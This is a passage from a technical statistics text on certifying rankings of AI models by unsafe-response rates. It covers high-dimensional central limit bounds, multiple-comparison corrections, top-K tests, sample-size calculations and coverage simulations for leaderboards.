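By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations has a nearly normal error. The textbook form covers a fixed number of averages. The critical value depends on the largest error among all the gaps, so the analyst needs a version that holds for all the averages at once. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved one in their 2013 *Annals of Statistics* paper on the multiplier bootstrap and extended it in *Central Limit Theorems and Bootstrap in High Dimensions* (2017).

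Divide each influence value by the standard deviation of its gap, and collect the $q$ results for observation $i$ in a vector $Z_i$. Let $G$ be a normal vector with the same correlations. In the form that Li and colleagues use, the 2017 theorem gives

$$\sup_{R}\left|P\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i\in R\Big)-P(G\in R)\right|\;\le\; C\left(\frac{B^2\log^7(nq)}{n}\right)^{1/6}.$$

Here $R$ ranges over all rectangles, which are sets that restrict each coordinate to its own interval. Ranking depends on the event that every standardised error lies between $-c$ and $c$, which is a rectangle. The theorem does not specify the value of the constant $C$.

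The theorem makes three demands on the data.

- **Independence.** The observations must be independent of one another. Within one observation, the $q$ influence values may depend on each other in any way.
- **Variance.** The variance of each coordinate must stay away from zero. Standardising sets it to one, provided that the gap has some sampling variation in the first place.
- **Tails.** $B$ limits how extreme a single standardised influence value can be. If no value exceeds $B$ in size, the formal requirements on third moments, fourth moments and tail probabilities all hold.

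The theorem doesn't restrict the correlations between gaps, and it allows the singular covariance matrix that a full set of pairwise gaps produces. The bound depends on the number of gaps only through a logarithm. With 81,150 votes and thirty models, going from one category to ten multiplies the number of gaps by ten but raises the bound by only 15%.

The bootstrap adds a second approximation because the true correlations are unknown, so the multipliers simulate a normal vector with the estimated ones. A further result shows that if every estimated correlation is close to its true value, the largest error has nearly the same distribution under the estimated correlations as under the true ones. The largest of many normal variables is also not concentrated near any single value, so a small mistake in the critical value causes only a small mistake in coverage.

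For prompts that every model answers, the tail condition has a simple reading. Suppose two models receive different verdicts on $D$ of $n$ prompts and have similar unsafe rates. The paired difference is $\pm1$ on the discordant prompts and zero elsewhere, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{D/n}$. A discordant prompt then has a standardised influence value of about $\sqrt{n/D}$, and

$$\frac{B^2}{n}\approx\frac{n/D}{n}=\frac{1}{D}.$$

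The number of prompts cancels except inside the logarithm, so the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of discordant prompts for the pair of models with the fewest. In the four-model example, X and Y had 25 discordant prompts out of 500, and each of those 25 lay about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. Adding thousands of prompts that both models handle safely would not improve the approximation. If two models never receive different verdicts, the estimated standard error is zero and the method has nothing to calibrate.

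### Faster rates and skewed data

Later work improved the rate. *Improved Central Limit Theorem and Bootstrap Approximations in High Dimensions* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov, Kato and Koike, 2019) replaced the power 1/6 with 1/4 and the seventh power of the logarithm with the fifth. *Nearly Optimal Central Limit Theorem and Bootstrap Approximations in High Dimensions* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Koike, 2020) came close to the best possible rate for bounded data, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. This result requires a nonsingular covariance matrix. The covariance matrix of all pairwise gaps among three or more models is singular, so the fastest rate does not directly apply to a full ranking.

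A separate concern is that normal multipliers reproduce the mean and variance of the errors but not their skewness. The simulated errors are symmetric even when the real errors are not, which is often the case. In the four-model example, W alone failed on one prompt and Z alone failed on 26, so the influence values for this pair have a skewness of about 3.6. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the skewness to 0.16, compared with zero for a normal distribution. If failures were rarer, more skewness would remain after averaging.

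Symmetric two-sided intervals are partly protected because misses become more frequent on one side and less frequent on the other, and these effects cancel to a first approximation. One-sided intervals, such as those used to shortlist possible top-K members, lack this protection.

Li and colleagues use normal multipliers, which do not preserve the skewness of the data, but an analyst can choose multipliers that do. A standard choice takes the value 1.618 with probability 0.276 and −0.618 otherwise, which gives a mean of zero, a variance of one and a third moment of one. Resampling whole prompts also preserves the skewness. *Beyond Gaussian Approximation* (Deng and Zhang, 2017) analysed bootstraps directly, without an intermediate normal approximation. It showed that the sample size needs to be well above the fifth power of the logarithm of the family size, rather than the seventh.

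### What the theory for pooled votes assumes

Paired differences on shared prompts are exact averages, so the theorem applies to them almost directly. The gaps that Li and colleagues estimate from votes are only approximately averages, so much of their proof and most of their conditions are needed to show that the remainder is negligible. They prove that the rank ranges cover the true ranks with probability at least $1-\alpha-o(1)$, where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as the data grow. This result holds for one model in one category and for one model in all categories. For the complete table, they prove that the inner and outer top-K sets bracket the true set in every category at once.

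| Condition | Meaning for votes | Counterpart for shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent comparisons | Votes are independent, and the chance of a win depends only on the score gap in that category | Prompts are independent; verdicts may follow any pattern |
| Near-uniform sampling | Every category, and every pair of models within it, gets a share of votes within a constant factor of an equal share | None, since every model answers every prompt |
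| Known sampling design | The analyst knows how often the platform draws each category and pair | None |
| Bounded scores | No score exceeds a fixed limit, so no contest is almost certain | Every pair has enough discordant prompts |
| Low rank | A few factors of comparable strength generate the whole table of scores | None |
| Incoherence | No single category or model dominates the factors | None |
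| Alignment | The shared factors carry information about every score gap | None |
| Stable inversion | Solving for the weights does not amplify errors too much | None |
| Enough data | The number of votes greatly exceeds the larger dimension of the table | Enough discordant prompts for the size of the family |

The first condition includes the assumption that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model holds, which rules out cycles where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Votes are also not independent if one visitor casts many of them with the same habits, because those votes share a source of error.

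Li and colleagues assume a randomised design in which a protocol fixes the sampling probabilities. An arena can randomise the pair of models, but visitors decide what to ask, and the categories in the analysis of the 81,150 votes come from the platform's metadata, so their probabilities are unknown. Li and colleagues say that an analyst could estimate these probabilities from a separate sample, which would add another error term.

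Bounding the scores guarantees that each vote carries a minimum amount of information. In their simulations, Li and colleagues allow scores between −5 and 5, so two models can differ by at most 10. A vote on a pair that far apart carries only 0.000045 units of information, compared with 0.25 for an evenly matched pair. The theorems hold for any fixed limit on the scores, but their unspecified constants grow quickly as the limit rises.

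The low-rank theory treats the number of factors as known, but in the real-data analysis Li and colleagues chose three after inspecting scores fitted to the same votes. Every factor must also be strong, and the table as a whole must contain substantial differences between models. This excludes a table in which all models are tied in every category, because all the centred scores would be zero and there would be no factors to estimate. Ties between particular models are allowed. The theory for shared prompts does cover the all-tied case, in which every declared winner is false.

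Incoherence limits how concentrated the factors can be in a single row of the table. With ten categories and three factors, an even spread would give each category a squared weight of 0.3. The largest possible weight is 1, so no category can exceed an even share by more than a factor of 3.3. In a table this small the condition cannot fail outright, but an uneven spread still makes the constants worse.

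Alignment fails, for example, when a category has nothing to do with the shared factors and two models have identical factor values. The low-rank model then sets their gap in that category to zero, and no small change that preserves the low-rank structure can alter it, so votes on the pair provide no usable information about the gap. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming alignment, and they point out that incoherence doesn't imply it. The obvious candidate for such a category is a kind of harm unrelated to the others. Whether safety categories are similar enough to avoid this problem is an empirical question.

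Stable inversion concerns the equations that give the weights for the one-step correction. The number $C_A$ measures how much solving these equations can magnify errors. It stays bounded when all contests are close and sampling is exactly uniform, but in general it can grow with the square root of the table's larger dimension. The theory requires enough votes to offset this magnification.

Fan and colleagues rank items from votes with fewer assumptions. They analyse one set of items at a time, so they need no low-rank structure, incoherence or alignment. They still assume that scores are bounded, that each pair is selected for comparison at random with the same probability, and that every selected pair receives the same number of independent votes. Earlier work on the same problem required that number to exceed the square of the number of items, which for thirty models means more than 900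 votes per pair, before a further logarithmic factor. Fan and colleagues reduced the requirement to a power of a logarithm. Their approach loses the gain from pooling categories but avoids the risk that the shared factors are wrong.

### How large the error bound is

The main inference theorem of Li and colleagues, Theorem 4.1, bounds the difference between the true probability of a rectangle and its normal approximation. Apart from unspecified constants, the bound is the sum $E_1+E_2$, where

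$$E_1=C_A\,(\bar d/n)^{1/2}\,[\ln(n\bar d)]^{c/2}\quad\text{and}\quad E_2=(\bar d/n)^{1/6}\,[\ln(nq)]^{7/6}.$$

In both terms, $\bar d$ is the number of categories or the number of models, whichever is larger. In $E_2$, which comes from the 2017 theorem, $\bar d$ replaces $B^2$ because a standardised influence value can be as large as a constant times $\sqrt{\bar d}$. The exponent $c$ is at least 7.

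The real data have $n=81{,}150$ votes and $\bar d=30$. Counting each of the 4,350 gaps in both directions gives $q=8{,}700$. The natural logarithm of $nq$ is then 20.4, so $E_2\approx(30\times20.4^7/81{,}150)^{1/6}\approx9.0$. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 9 gives no information about coverage. With the unknown constant set to one, the term would fall below 1 at about 3.4 trillion votes and reach 0.05 at about $5\times10^{21}$ votes.

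The first term is even larger, about 234 with $C_A=1$ and $c=7$. The theory's explicit condition on the amount of data leads to the same conclusion. With its constant set to one, the condition requires more than $30\log^7(30n)$ votes, or about 4.5 billion at this sample size.

The newer rates reduce this term too little to help. For the same data, the 2019 result gives about 6.0 instead of 9.0, and the 2020 result would give 5.9 even if its condition on the covariance matrix held. The simpler setting of shared prompts does not help either. The four-model example, with 500 prompts, twelve ordered gaps and 25 discordant prompts, gives 7.3 under the 2017 theorem. The term is large mainly because the result has to cover all the gaps at once. For a single gap, Li and colleagues bound the error in the main part of the estimate by a constant times $\sqrt{\bar d/n}$, and $\sqrt{\bar d/n}$ is about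 0.019 here.

Theorem 4.1 treats $q$ as fixed while the number of votes grows, so inserting 8,700 only illustrates the scale. The appendix covers families whose size $p$ grows with the table, up to the cube of $\bar d$. It requires $\bar d\log^7(pn)/n$ to approach zero and adds terms for the estimated correlations and standard errors. Each term vanishes in the limit, but the proof does not turn their sum into a numerical guarantee for any particular sample.

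These bounds must hold for every distribution that satisfies the conditions, and the proofs are not designed to give small constants, so a value of 9 is not an estimate of the actual error. Under the theorem, true coverage with 81,150 votes could be very close to 95% or well below it. To measure it, an analyst would have to run simulations with known true scores and count how often the certificates are right.

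## Calculation: how much the correction widens intervals and raises the data needed

The error bounds in the theorems are too loose to describe a real table, but anyone can calculate how much wider simultaneous intervals are than pointwise ones. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ by the number of gaps $m$ and computes each interval at the stricter level. The critical value is then

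$$c=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance that at least one error occurs is never larger than the sum of the separate chances, so the correction works whatever the correlations between the gaps. Its critical value depends only on $m$, which makes it a convenient yardstick for the other methods.

### The claim determines the family

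Li and colleagues write that the choice of family "specifies the scientific claim". A developer that states only where its own model ranks in one category makes a much smaller claim than a testing institute that publishes certificates for 30 models in ten categories, so the developer can use a lower critical value.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts or votes, so a simultaneous interval needs $(c/1.96)^2$ times the data to be as narrow as a pointwise one.

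| Claim | Gaps | Bonferroni critical value | Data for the same interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of two models in one category | 1 | 1.96 | 1 |
| The rank of one model in one category | 29 | 3.13 | 2.6 times |
| The rank of one model in all ten categories | 290 | 3.76 | 3.7 times |
| All ranks in one category | 435 | 3.86 | 3.9 times |
| All ranks in all ten categories | 4,350 | 4.39 | 5.0 times |

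The data needed rises quickly over the first few gaps and more slowly after that. Going from one gap to 29 multiplies it by 2.6, while going from 290 to 4,350 adds only 36%. If the institute doubled its categories to twenty, the critical value would rise from 4.39 to 4.54, and each category would need 7% more prompts.

Rank ranges often widen less than the intervals used to compute them, because widening an interval changes a rank range only if it makes the interval include zero. Using reading scores from the PISA school tests, Mogstad and colleagues ranked Estonia between first and fifth of 36 countries when they considered Estonia alone, and between first and sixth when they considered all the countries at once.

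Correcting for a narrower family of comparisons supports only claims about that family. Al Mohamad and colleagues describe earlier work that corrected for the comparisons involving one institution, then repeated the procedure for each of the others. Each range was valid for its own institution, but the ranges did not hold jointly.

### How many prompts separate 5% from 2%

Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 5% and 2%, they answer the same prompts, and their failures are uncorrelated. The paired difference on one prompt has variance $0.05\times0.95+0.02\times0.98=0.0671$. The expected gap of 0.03 equals $c$ standard errors when

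$$n=\frac{c^2\times0.0671}{0.03^2}\approx74.6\,c^2.$$

At this sample size, the estimated gap is about as likely to fall short of the threshold as to exceed it, so the analyst has only about a 50% chance of certifying the sign. To raise that chance to 80%, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) replaces $c$ with $c+0.84$ in the formula.

| Claim | Prompts per category for even odds | Prompts per category for an 80% chance |
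|---|---|---|
| One gap | 286 | 585 |
| One model, one category | 732 | 1,178 |
| One model, ten categories | 1,052 | 1,576 |
| All models, ten categories | 1,435 | 2,038 |

These odds are for one gap, but a certificate can require many. If the model has to beat several rivals that are all at 5%, its chance of a certificate is lower. With separate prompts in each category, reaching even odds in the last row requires 14,350 prompts and 430,500 responses to judge.

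The second column of sample sizes grows by a factor of 3.5 from top to bottom, compared with 5 for the first, because the added 0.84 is the same for every family and reduces the relative effect of the correction. Published multiples can therefore look smaller than those in the first table. For a family of 40 comparisons, Kotawala reports a critical value of 3.227 and 2.11 times the data, which is the multiple at 80% power. Keeping the interval width unchanged would take 2.7 times the data.

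Close rates raise the number of prompts needed more than large families of comparisons do. A single comparison needs about 1,870 prompts for a 50% chance of separating 3% from 2%, which is more than the full table needed for a three-point gap. Separating 3% from 2% in the full table takes about 9,370 prompts per category.

Correlated failures reduce these numbers. If the two models' failures had a correlation of 0.3, the full-table requirement for 5% against 2% would fall from 1,435 prompts to about 1,040. The correlation cannot exceed 0.62 at these rates, because the model that fails more often must sometimes fail alone. At that limit, every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the other, and 622 prompts are enough. Kotawala warns that a common mistake in adjusting for correlation gives about half the correct number. Several standard calculators return a sample size based on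 the variance of one model's outcomes, which users then multiply by one minus the correlation. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, this method gives 515 prompts when 1,028 are needed.

The normal approximation is rough when failures are few, but an exact test gives a minimum number of discordant prompts without it. If two models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either one. Even if all of them favour the same model, certifying one gap at the 5% level takes at least 6 discordant prompts. The Bonferroni correction raises that minimum to 11 for 29 gaps and 18 for 4,350. With the correction for 4,350 gaps, a model with no failures in a category of 164 prompts can be certified as safer only if the other model fails at least 18 prompts, or about 11%.

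### How much the bootstrap saves

Bonferroni's correction ignores the overlap between gaps. The multiplier bootstrap accounts for it, but the gain is modest in the standard case. For 30 independent and equally precise scores, Tukey's exact all-pairs value is about 3.75, compared with 3.86 for Bonferroni, so the analyst needs 6% less data. For the rank of one model named in advance, the value is about 3.00 instead of 3.13, which reduces the data needed by 8%.

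The saving is even smaller across categories. If every category has its own prompts, there are ten separate chances of a large error in ten categories, and the critical value for the full table is about 4.34 instead of 4.39, which reduces the data needed by about 2%.

The bootstrap improves more on Bonferroni when several categories share the same prompts. In the extreme case, where ten categories have identical prompts and verdicts, the correct critical value stays at 3.75. Bonferroni uses 4.39, so 27% of the data it requires is unnecessary. Benchmarks whose annotators label each response for several harms fall between this extreme and independent categories, as do pooled preference scores.

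A 2% saving hardly justifies a much more complex correction. Bonferroni also has an advantage in small categories because it needs only a valid test of each gap, so an analyst can use exact tests when failures are rare. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size.

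### Stepwise corrections

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni by testing the p-values in order, comparing the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. It always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni and requires no assumption about correlations. The bootstrap also has stepwise versions, called stepdown tests.

The need to control errors in the sign of each gap limits how much data Holm's method can save for ranks. The full table has 8,700 one-sided hypotheses, and at least 4,350 always remain in the family because the method can reject only one direction for each gap. Holm's critical value therefore starts at 4.39 and never falls below 4.23, even when the data establish the direction of almost every gap. This reduces the data needed by at most 7%.

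Simulations in other fields favour the stepdown bootstrap. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (2021) found that, in simulations of medical trials that randomise whole groups of patients, Holm's method and the Romano-Wolf stepdown test both kept the family-wise error rate at its stated level, but the stepdown test was more efficient. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) found that, for regression coefficients, the stepdown test made the most correct discoveries of the methods that controlled this rate.

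### Smaller claims about the top of the table

A reader who cares only about the top of the ranking can use multiple comparisons with the best, which Hsu and Bofinger developed in the 1980s. It compares each model with the best of the others, so it doesn't need to establish the sign of every gap. Its error guarantee involves only the gaps between the truly best model and the other 29, each in one direction. For 30 independent, equally precise scores, the critical value is about 2.74. The method confirms that the leader is best if it is at least 2.74 standard errors ahead of the runner-up, and it rules out any model that trails the leader by at least that much. It needs about half as much data as the all-pairs method, but it doesn't determine the order of the other models.

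For larger K, Mogstad and colleagues construct a direct confidence set for the K best. Whether a model belongs among the K best depends only on how many rivals are better, so the test takes the K-th largest of the rivals' standardised leads over the model and excludes the model if that lead exceeds a critical value. After each round of exclusions, the test recalculates the critical value for the remaining candidates. With K = 1 and 30 equally precise scores, the critical value starts at 3.75 and falls to 2.74 if only one candidate is left.

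The usual alternative, projection, computes rank ranges for all the models and keeps those whose range reaches K or better. The direct sets were smaller in simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, but they can be slow to compute. For K = 5 and 30 models, the general version searches 27,405 subsets of rivals. The software by Chetverikov and colleagues offers only projection. Both methods produce a shortlist, but being on it does not establish that a model is in the top K.

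The claim that needs the least data is that the K models with the best estimates are exactly the true top K. Sood (2025) proves in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* that this claim needs no correction for the number of models. The analyst computes the standardised lead of every model inside the observed top K over every model outside it, and makes the claim if the smallest lead exceeds 1.96. If the claim is false, at least one model in the observed top K is actually worse than one outside it, and its lead over that model is unlikely to exceed 1.96. The proof accounts for the analyst using the same data to pick the K models and to test them.

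| Claim about 30 models in one category | Method | Critical value | Data relative to one gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of every gap | Bonferroni | 3.86 | 3.9 times |
| The sign of every gap | Bootstrap maximum | 3.75 | 3.7 times |
| The rank of one model named in advance | Bootstrap maximum | 3.00 | 2.3 times |
| Which model is best | Comparisons with the best | 2.74 | 2.0 times |
| The observed top K is the true top K | Sood's test | 1.96 | 1.0 times |

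In the earlier example with models W, X, Y and Z, the smallest lead across the boundary for K = 2 is X's lead over Y, at 2.2 standard errors. Sood's test confirms W and X as the two safest models, while the simultaneous intervals left X unresolved. The results are compatible because the intervals also guard against errors in every other statement a reader might take from the table, for any K.

Sood's test confirms either the whole top-K set or nothing. If X had led Y by 1.9 standard errors, the test would not have confirmed even W, whose place in the top two is clear. It also covers only one category and one K. An analyst who wanted to confirm the top K in each of ten categories could divide the 5% among the ten claims, which raises the critical value to 2.81. That is still far below 4.39, so an institute that wants to publish only complete top-K sets, with K fixed in advance, should consider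 this test before the full simultaneous method.

### Would the false discovery rate be enough?

Limiting the chance of even one error among 4,350 signs to 5% can seem excessive. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for applied economists, notes that family-wise corrections become increasingly severe as the number of hypotheses grows. The main alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the claims made. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

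$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and declares the first $i$ results. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have coherent preferences, uses this procedure. If it declares 100 results at the 5% level, no more than about five should be false on average.

In the regression simulations of *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings*, Benjamini-Hochberg made more correct discoveries than any family-wise method. In the example with four models, the p-value for X's lead over Y is 0.028, the fourth smallest of six and below its limit of 0.033. The lead is therefore significant, so X regains its certificate and Y drops out of the top two. The verdicts are the same as with no correction.

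That leniency is a problem for top-K certificates, because easy comparisons lower the threshold for hard ones. Suppose that in each of ten categories the models at places K and K+1 are almost exactly equal, and the other 4,340 gaps are large enough to be obvious. The obvious gaps lower the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold to about 1.96 standard errors. Each of the ten close pairs then has a 2.5% chance of a claim in the wrong direction, and with separate prompts the chance of at least one wrong claim is 22%. Each wrong claim certifies the wrong model and excludes the right one. The false discovery rate is still only about 0.006%, far below the permitted 5%.

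Controlling the false discovery rate among certificates instead of gaps would remove this dilution. But a full table has 300 verdicts, and a 5% rate would allow about 15 false ones if all were resolved. A buyer choosing a model for a crisis helpline reads one or two verdicts, and correct verdicts elsewhere don't help if the one for self-harm is wrong. A regulator who attaches a legal consequence to a certificate also needs that particular certificate to be correct.

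The false discovery rate suits screening, where someone will check the claims before acting on them. A laboratory that uses a cheap benchmark to choose ten models for expensive manual testing loses little if one choice is wrong, and it may lose more by overlooking a good candidate. For published certificates, the family-wise error rate is the better target, and an institute that can't afford the extra data can make fewer claims.

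### Choosing claims after seeing the data

Reducing the number of claims works only if the analyst does it before seeing the results. Suppose 30 models are equally safe and an analyst computes a rank range for one of them with the critical value of 3.00. If the analyst named the model beforehand, the chance of a false claim is 5%. If the analyst picks whichever model came first, there is about a 38% chance that its intervals will falsely show it to be better than at least one other model. The chance is higher because the critical value accounts for only the 29 gaps between that model and the others, while picking the leader involved all 435 gaps among the 30 models.

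Categories create the same problem. An analyst who runs ten separate analyses at the 5% level and publishes only the category with a striking result has up to a 40% chance of making a false claim. Choosing K, merging categories or leaving out models after looking at the ranking can have the same effect. Kotawala avoids this by declaring the families before observing any p-values. The alternative is to use the full family, which lets readers pick any model, category or K afterwards.

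Simultaneous rank ranges don't correct the leader's reported unsafe rate. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that each model's score is unbiased on its own, but sorting the scores introduces a selection effect that no single model's standard error captures. If 30 independent models all had a true unsafe rate of 3% and each answered 500 prompts, the lowest rate in the table would typically be about 1.6%, which understates the leader's true rate by almost half.

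*Inference After Ranking with Applications to Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) constructs intervals for the true scores of whichever candidates the data select. The method uses a small part of the 5% error allowance to bound the true gaps that determine the selection, then allows for the largest error among the candidates that could plausibly have been selected given those bounds. In the paper's simulations, the intervals were up to 27% shorter than those from projection, which allows for every possible selection. A safety table could include these intervals for the unsafe rates of its certified models, alongside the rank ranges.

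### Adding models later

The models in a public table rarely stay the same for long. Adding a 31st model to the full table creates 300 new gaps but raises the critical value only from 4.39 to 4.40. Going from 30 models to 60 raises it to 4.68, which requires 14% more data per category. Even a small rise can remove a certificate from a model that only just passed, without any new evidence about that model.

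The new gaps themselves matter more. With K = 5, a model needs 25 rivals certified below it when there are 30 models, and 26 when there are 31. A model that had exactly 25 keeps its certificate only if it is also certified safer than the newcomer. If the newcomer has answered few prompts, its intervals will be wide and can leave several established models unresolved. An institute can limit this by requiring every new model to answer the full set of prompts before it enters the table.

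The chance of a false claim also grows with each new edition. If an institute published twelve monthly editions, each with fresh data and a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false claim during the year could reach 46%. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes that methods designed for a fixed evaluation budget do not protect against errors from checking the ranking repeatedly.

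If the number of editions is known, the institute can divide the 5% error rate among them. For twelve editions of the full table, the critical value rises to 4.90, and each edition needs 25% more data than a single edition would. If the number isn't known in advance, the institute needs limits that hold at every sample size simultaneously. Khosravi and Huo build such limits for ranks. Kotawala estimates that, for a single pair of models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, a limit of this kind requires about 2.15 times as much data as a test run once. Before the first edition, an institute that expects its table to grow should therefore fix the largest number of models, the number of categories and the number of editions that its error rate has to cover.

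## Simulation: coverage when the true ranking is known

The calculations above assume that estimated gaps have nearly normal errors, but the theorems don't establish how close to normal the errors are at a realistic sample size. An analyst can't check coverage on a real leaderboard, because nobody knows the true ranks. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true scores, generates many artificial studies from them, runs the whole method on each one and counts how often the rank ranges contain the true ranks.

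Coverage estimated by simulation has sampling error. If true coverage is 95%, the observed coverage has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 simulated studies and about 0.7 with 1,000. A hundred studies can therefore show that a method with 60% coverage falls short, but they can't reliably distinguish 95% from 93%. Coverage also means little without the width of the rank ranges, because a range from 1st to 50th among 50 models always contains the true rank.

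### Pooled votes on 50 models in 50 categories

Li and colleagues simulated votes on 50 models in 50 categories. They drew five random factors for each model and each category, multiplied them to get the table of true scores, and rescaled the table so that no score exceeded 5 in absolute value. Each vote compared two models in one category, with the pair and the category drawn uniformly at random, and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model determined each model's chance of winning. The studies had between 4,000 and 32,000 votes. There are 61,250 combinations of a category and a pair, so even the largest study had about one vote for every two combinations.

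Before looking at intervals, Li and colleagues measured how well the estimated scores identify the top K models. The error is the share of top-K places that go to the wrong models, averaged over categories. "Pooled" is their low-rank method, and "separate" fits each category on its own.

| Votes | Votes per category | K = 5, pooled | K = 5, separate | K = 10, pooled | K = 10, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
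| 4,000 | 80 | 48% | 73% | 39% | 60% |
| 8,000 | 160 | 34% | 62% | 26% | 49% |
| 16,000 | 320 | 24% | 48% | 18% | 37% |
| 32,000 | 640 | 17% | 36% | 13% | 27% |

Picking models at random would give errors of 90% for K = 5 and 80% for K = 10. The pooled fit with 8,000 votes does slightly better than separate fits with 32,000, so pooling helps here about as much as collecting roughly four times as many votes. With 4,000 votes, a model appears in only about three votes per category. If it wins all three, no finite score fits its results best. This helps explain why the total estimation error was almost a hundred times larger for the separate fits than for the pooled fit. But even the pooled fit with 32,000 votes gets one in six of the top-five places wrong, so a leaderboard without intervals would still mislead readers.

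Li and colleagues also checked the normal approximation directly. In 500 simulated studies of 16,000 votes each, they estimated two score gaps that share a model. The 95% confidence region for the pair contained the true values in 95.0% of studies, and the estimated standard errors were too large by about 11% and 4%. This result is much more reassuring than the theoretical error bound, which is uninformative at this sample size. However, the check covers only two gaps, and a certificate depends on the largest error among dozens or thousands of them.

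### How many models the method certifies

To test rank ranges, Li and colleagues picked one model at random in each category and computed its range from 16,000 votes, using a critical value that covers the model's 49 gaps in that category. They set K to 10.

| One model in one category, 16,000 votes | Pooled | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contain the true rank | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Models correctly certified as in or out of the top 10 | 28.9% | 8.1% |
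| Average width of the range, out of 50 ranks | 36.7 | 44.6 |

Pooling more than triples the number of correct certificates, but about 71% of cases remain unresolved. The two-gap test suggests that this is because the method can certify only large gaps. Estimated standard errors in that test were about 0.6, and a family of 49 gaps needs a critical value of about 3.2, so a gap has to reach about 1.9 before the method certifies its sign, which corresponds to the better model winning 87% of votes against its rival.

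Li and colleagues count certificates of membership in the top 10 and exclusion from it together, but most are probably exclusions. Excluding a model requires evidence that 10 rivals are better, while certifying membership requires evidence that 40 are worse. A buyer who wants assurance that a particular model is in the top 10 may therefore get it less often than the 28.9% suggests.

The ranges from the separate fits miss the true rank in 3.3% of cases, within the permitted 5%, but the fits produce a correct certificate in only 8.1%. Every false certificate comes from a range that misses the true rank, so up to 29% of the certificates issued could be false. Coverage does not limit this share because it is measured across all studies, including the many that certify nothing.

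Each of these figures is based on 200 trials resampled from the runs that Li and colleagues executed. There may therefore be fewer than 200 independent studies, and the error margins they report could be too narrow.

### Coverage in all categories at once

In a more demanding test, Li and colleagues followed one model through all 50 categories with 32,000 votes, using a single critical value for all 2,450 gaps between it and the other models. In 5.6% of cases, the separate fits showed whether the model was in the top 10, and the pooled fit did so in more than five times as many. The ranges from the separate fits averaged 46.4 ranks.

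The coverage figures for this test are averages over categories, whereas the 95% target is for all 50 ranges to be correct in the same study. The separate fits' 99.0% coverage is therefore not directly comparable with the target. At that rate, a study contains an average of 0.5 wrong ranges. If the errors always occurred together, only 1% of studies would contain any. But separate fits use different votes for each category, so their errors should be nearly independent, and at least one range would then be wrong in about 40% of studies or more. With independent errors, 95% joint coverage would require about 99.9% coverage in each category.

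Li and colleagues report that the pooled method maintained its nominal coverage, but they assess this category by category too. Errors in the pooled fit are correlated across categories, so the average does not determine its joint coverage. They also did not simulate certificates for every model in every category, which would require the signs of all 61,250 gaps. The simulations therefore support the claim that pooling narrows rank ranges but do not test the joint guarantee that distinguishes the method from ordinary error bars.

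The simulated data also satisfy by construction the main conditions that the theory for pooled votes requires, including independent votes and a low-rank table of scores. The simulated models also differ more than real ones do. The average gap between two simulated models in a category is roughly 1.2. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, list overall scores for 45 models on the Arena platform, and the gap between the first and the last is about 1.4 on the same scale. Certifying real models would therefore take many more votes than the simulation suggests.

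### Rank bootstrapping under ties

Other simulations have tested nearly equal models, the case where methods that resample the ranks themselves fail. Al Mohamad and colleagues drew one normal estimate for each of ten institutions, all with the same standard error, and varied only how far apart the true values were. They compared the version of the rank bootstrap that widens each range until the ranges appear to hold jointly at 95% with ranges based on Tukey's simultaneous intervals for the differences between true values.

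| True values spread over | Joint coverage, rank bootstrap | Joint coverage, Tukey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard errors | 37% | 100% |
| 1 standard error | 54% | 99% |
| 7 standard errors | 84% | 100% |
| 15 standard errors | 90% | 100% |

If each model's unsafe rate had a standard error of one percentage point, these designs would correspond to ten models whose true rates lie within 0.1, 1, 7 and 15 points of each other. Widening the spread doesn't fix the rank bootstrap's coverage, which depends on how close the nearest models are to each other. In the design with a spread of 7, five of the ten true values lie within 0.3 standard errors of each other. Each figure comes from 100 simulated samples, so the last one could be off by several points, but the first two are far too low to be due to chance.

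Rank ranges usually contain the true ranks more often than the intervals used to build them contain the true differences. Here, even getting the direction of a difference wrong rarely produces a wrong range. If Tukey's method falsely declares one of ten almost equal institutions better than another, the first institution's range shrinks from 1–10 to 1–9, which is wrong only if its true rank is 10.

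Neuhof and Benjamini varied more features of the data. They simulated 10 or 30 models with 10 or 200 observations each, three noise levels, different correlations between models and different proportions of tied models. They compared a plain rank bootstrap with ranges based on paired t-tests and Holm's correction.

Without ties, average coverage was 98% for the bootstrap and more than 99% for the Holm-based ranges. Ties lowered the bootstrap's coverage to 66%, while the Holm-based ranges still covered 98%. More data did little to raise the bootstrap's coverage. It covered about 57% of true ranks, against a target of 95%, in simulations of 30 uncorrelated models with some ties, whether each model had 10 observations or 200.

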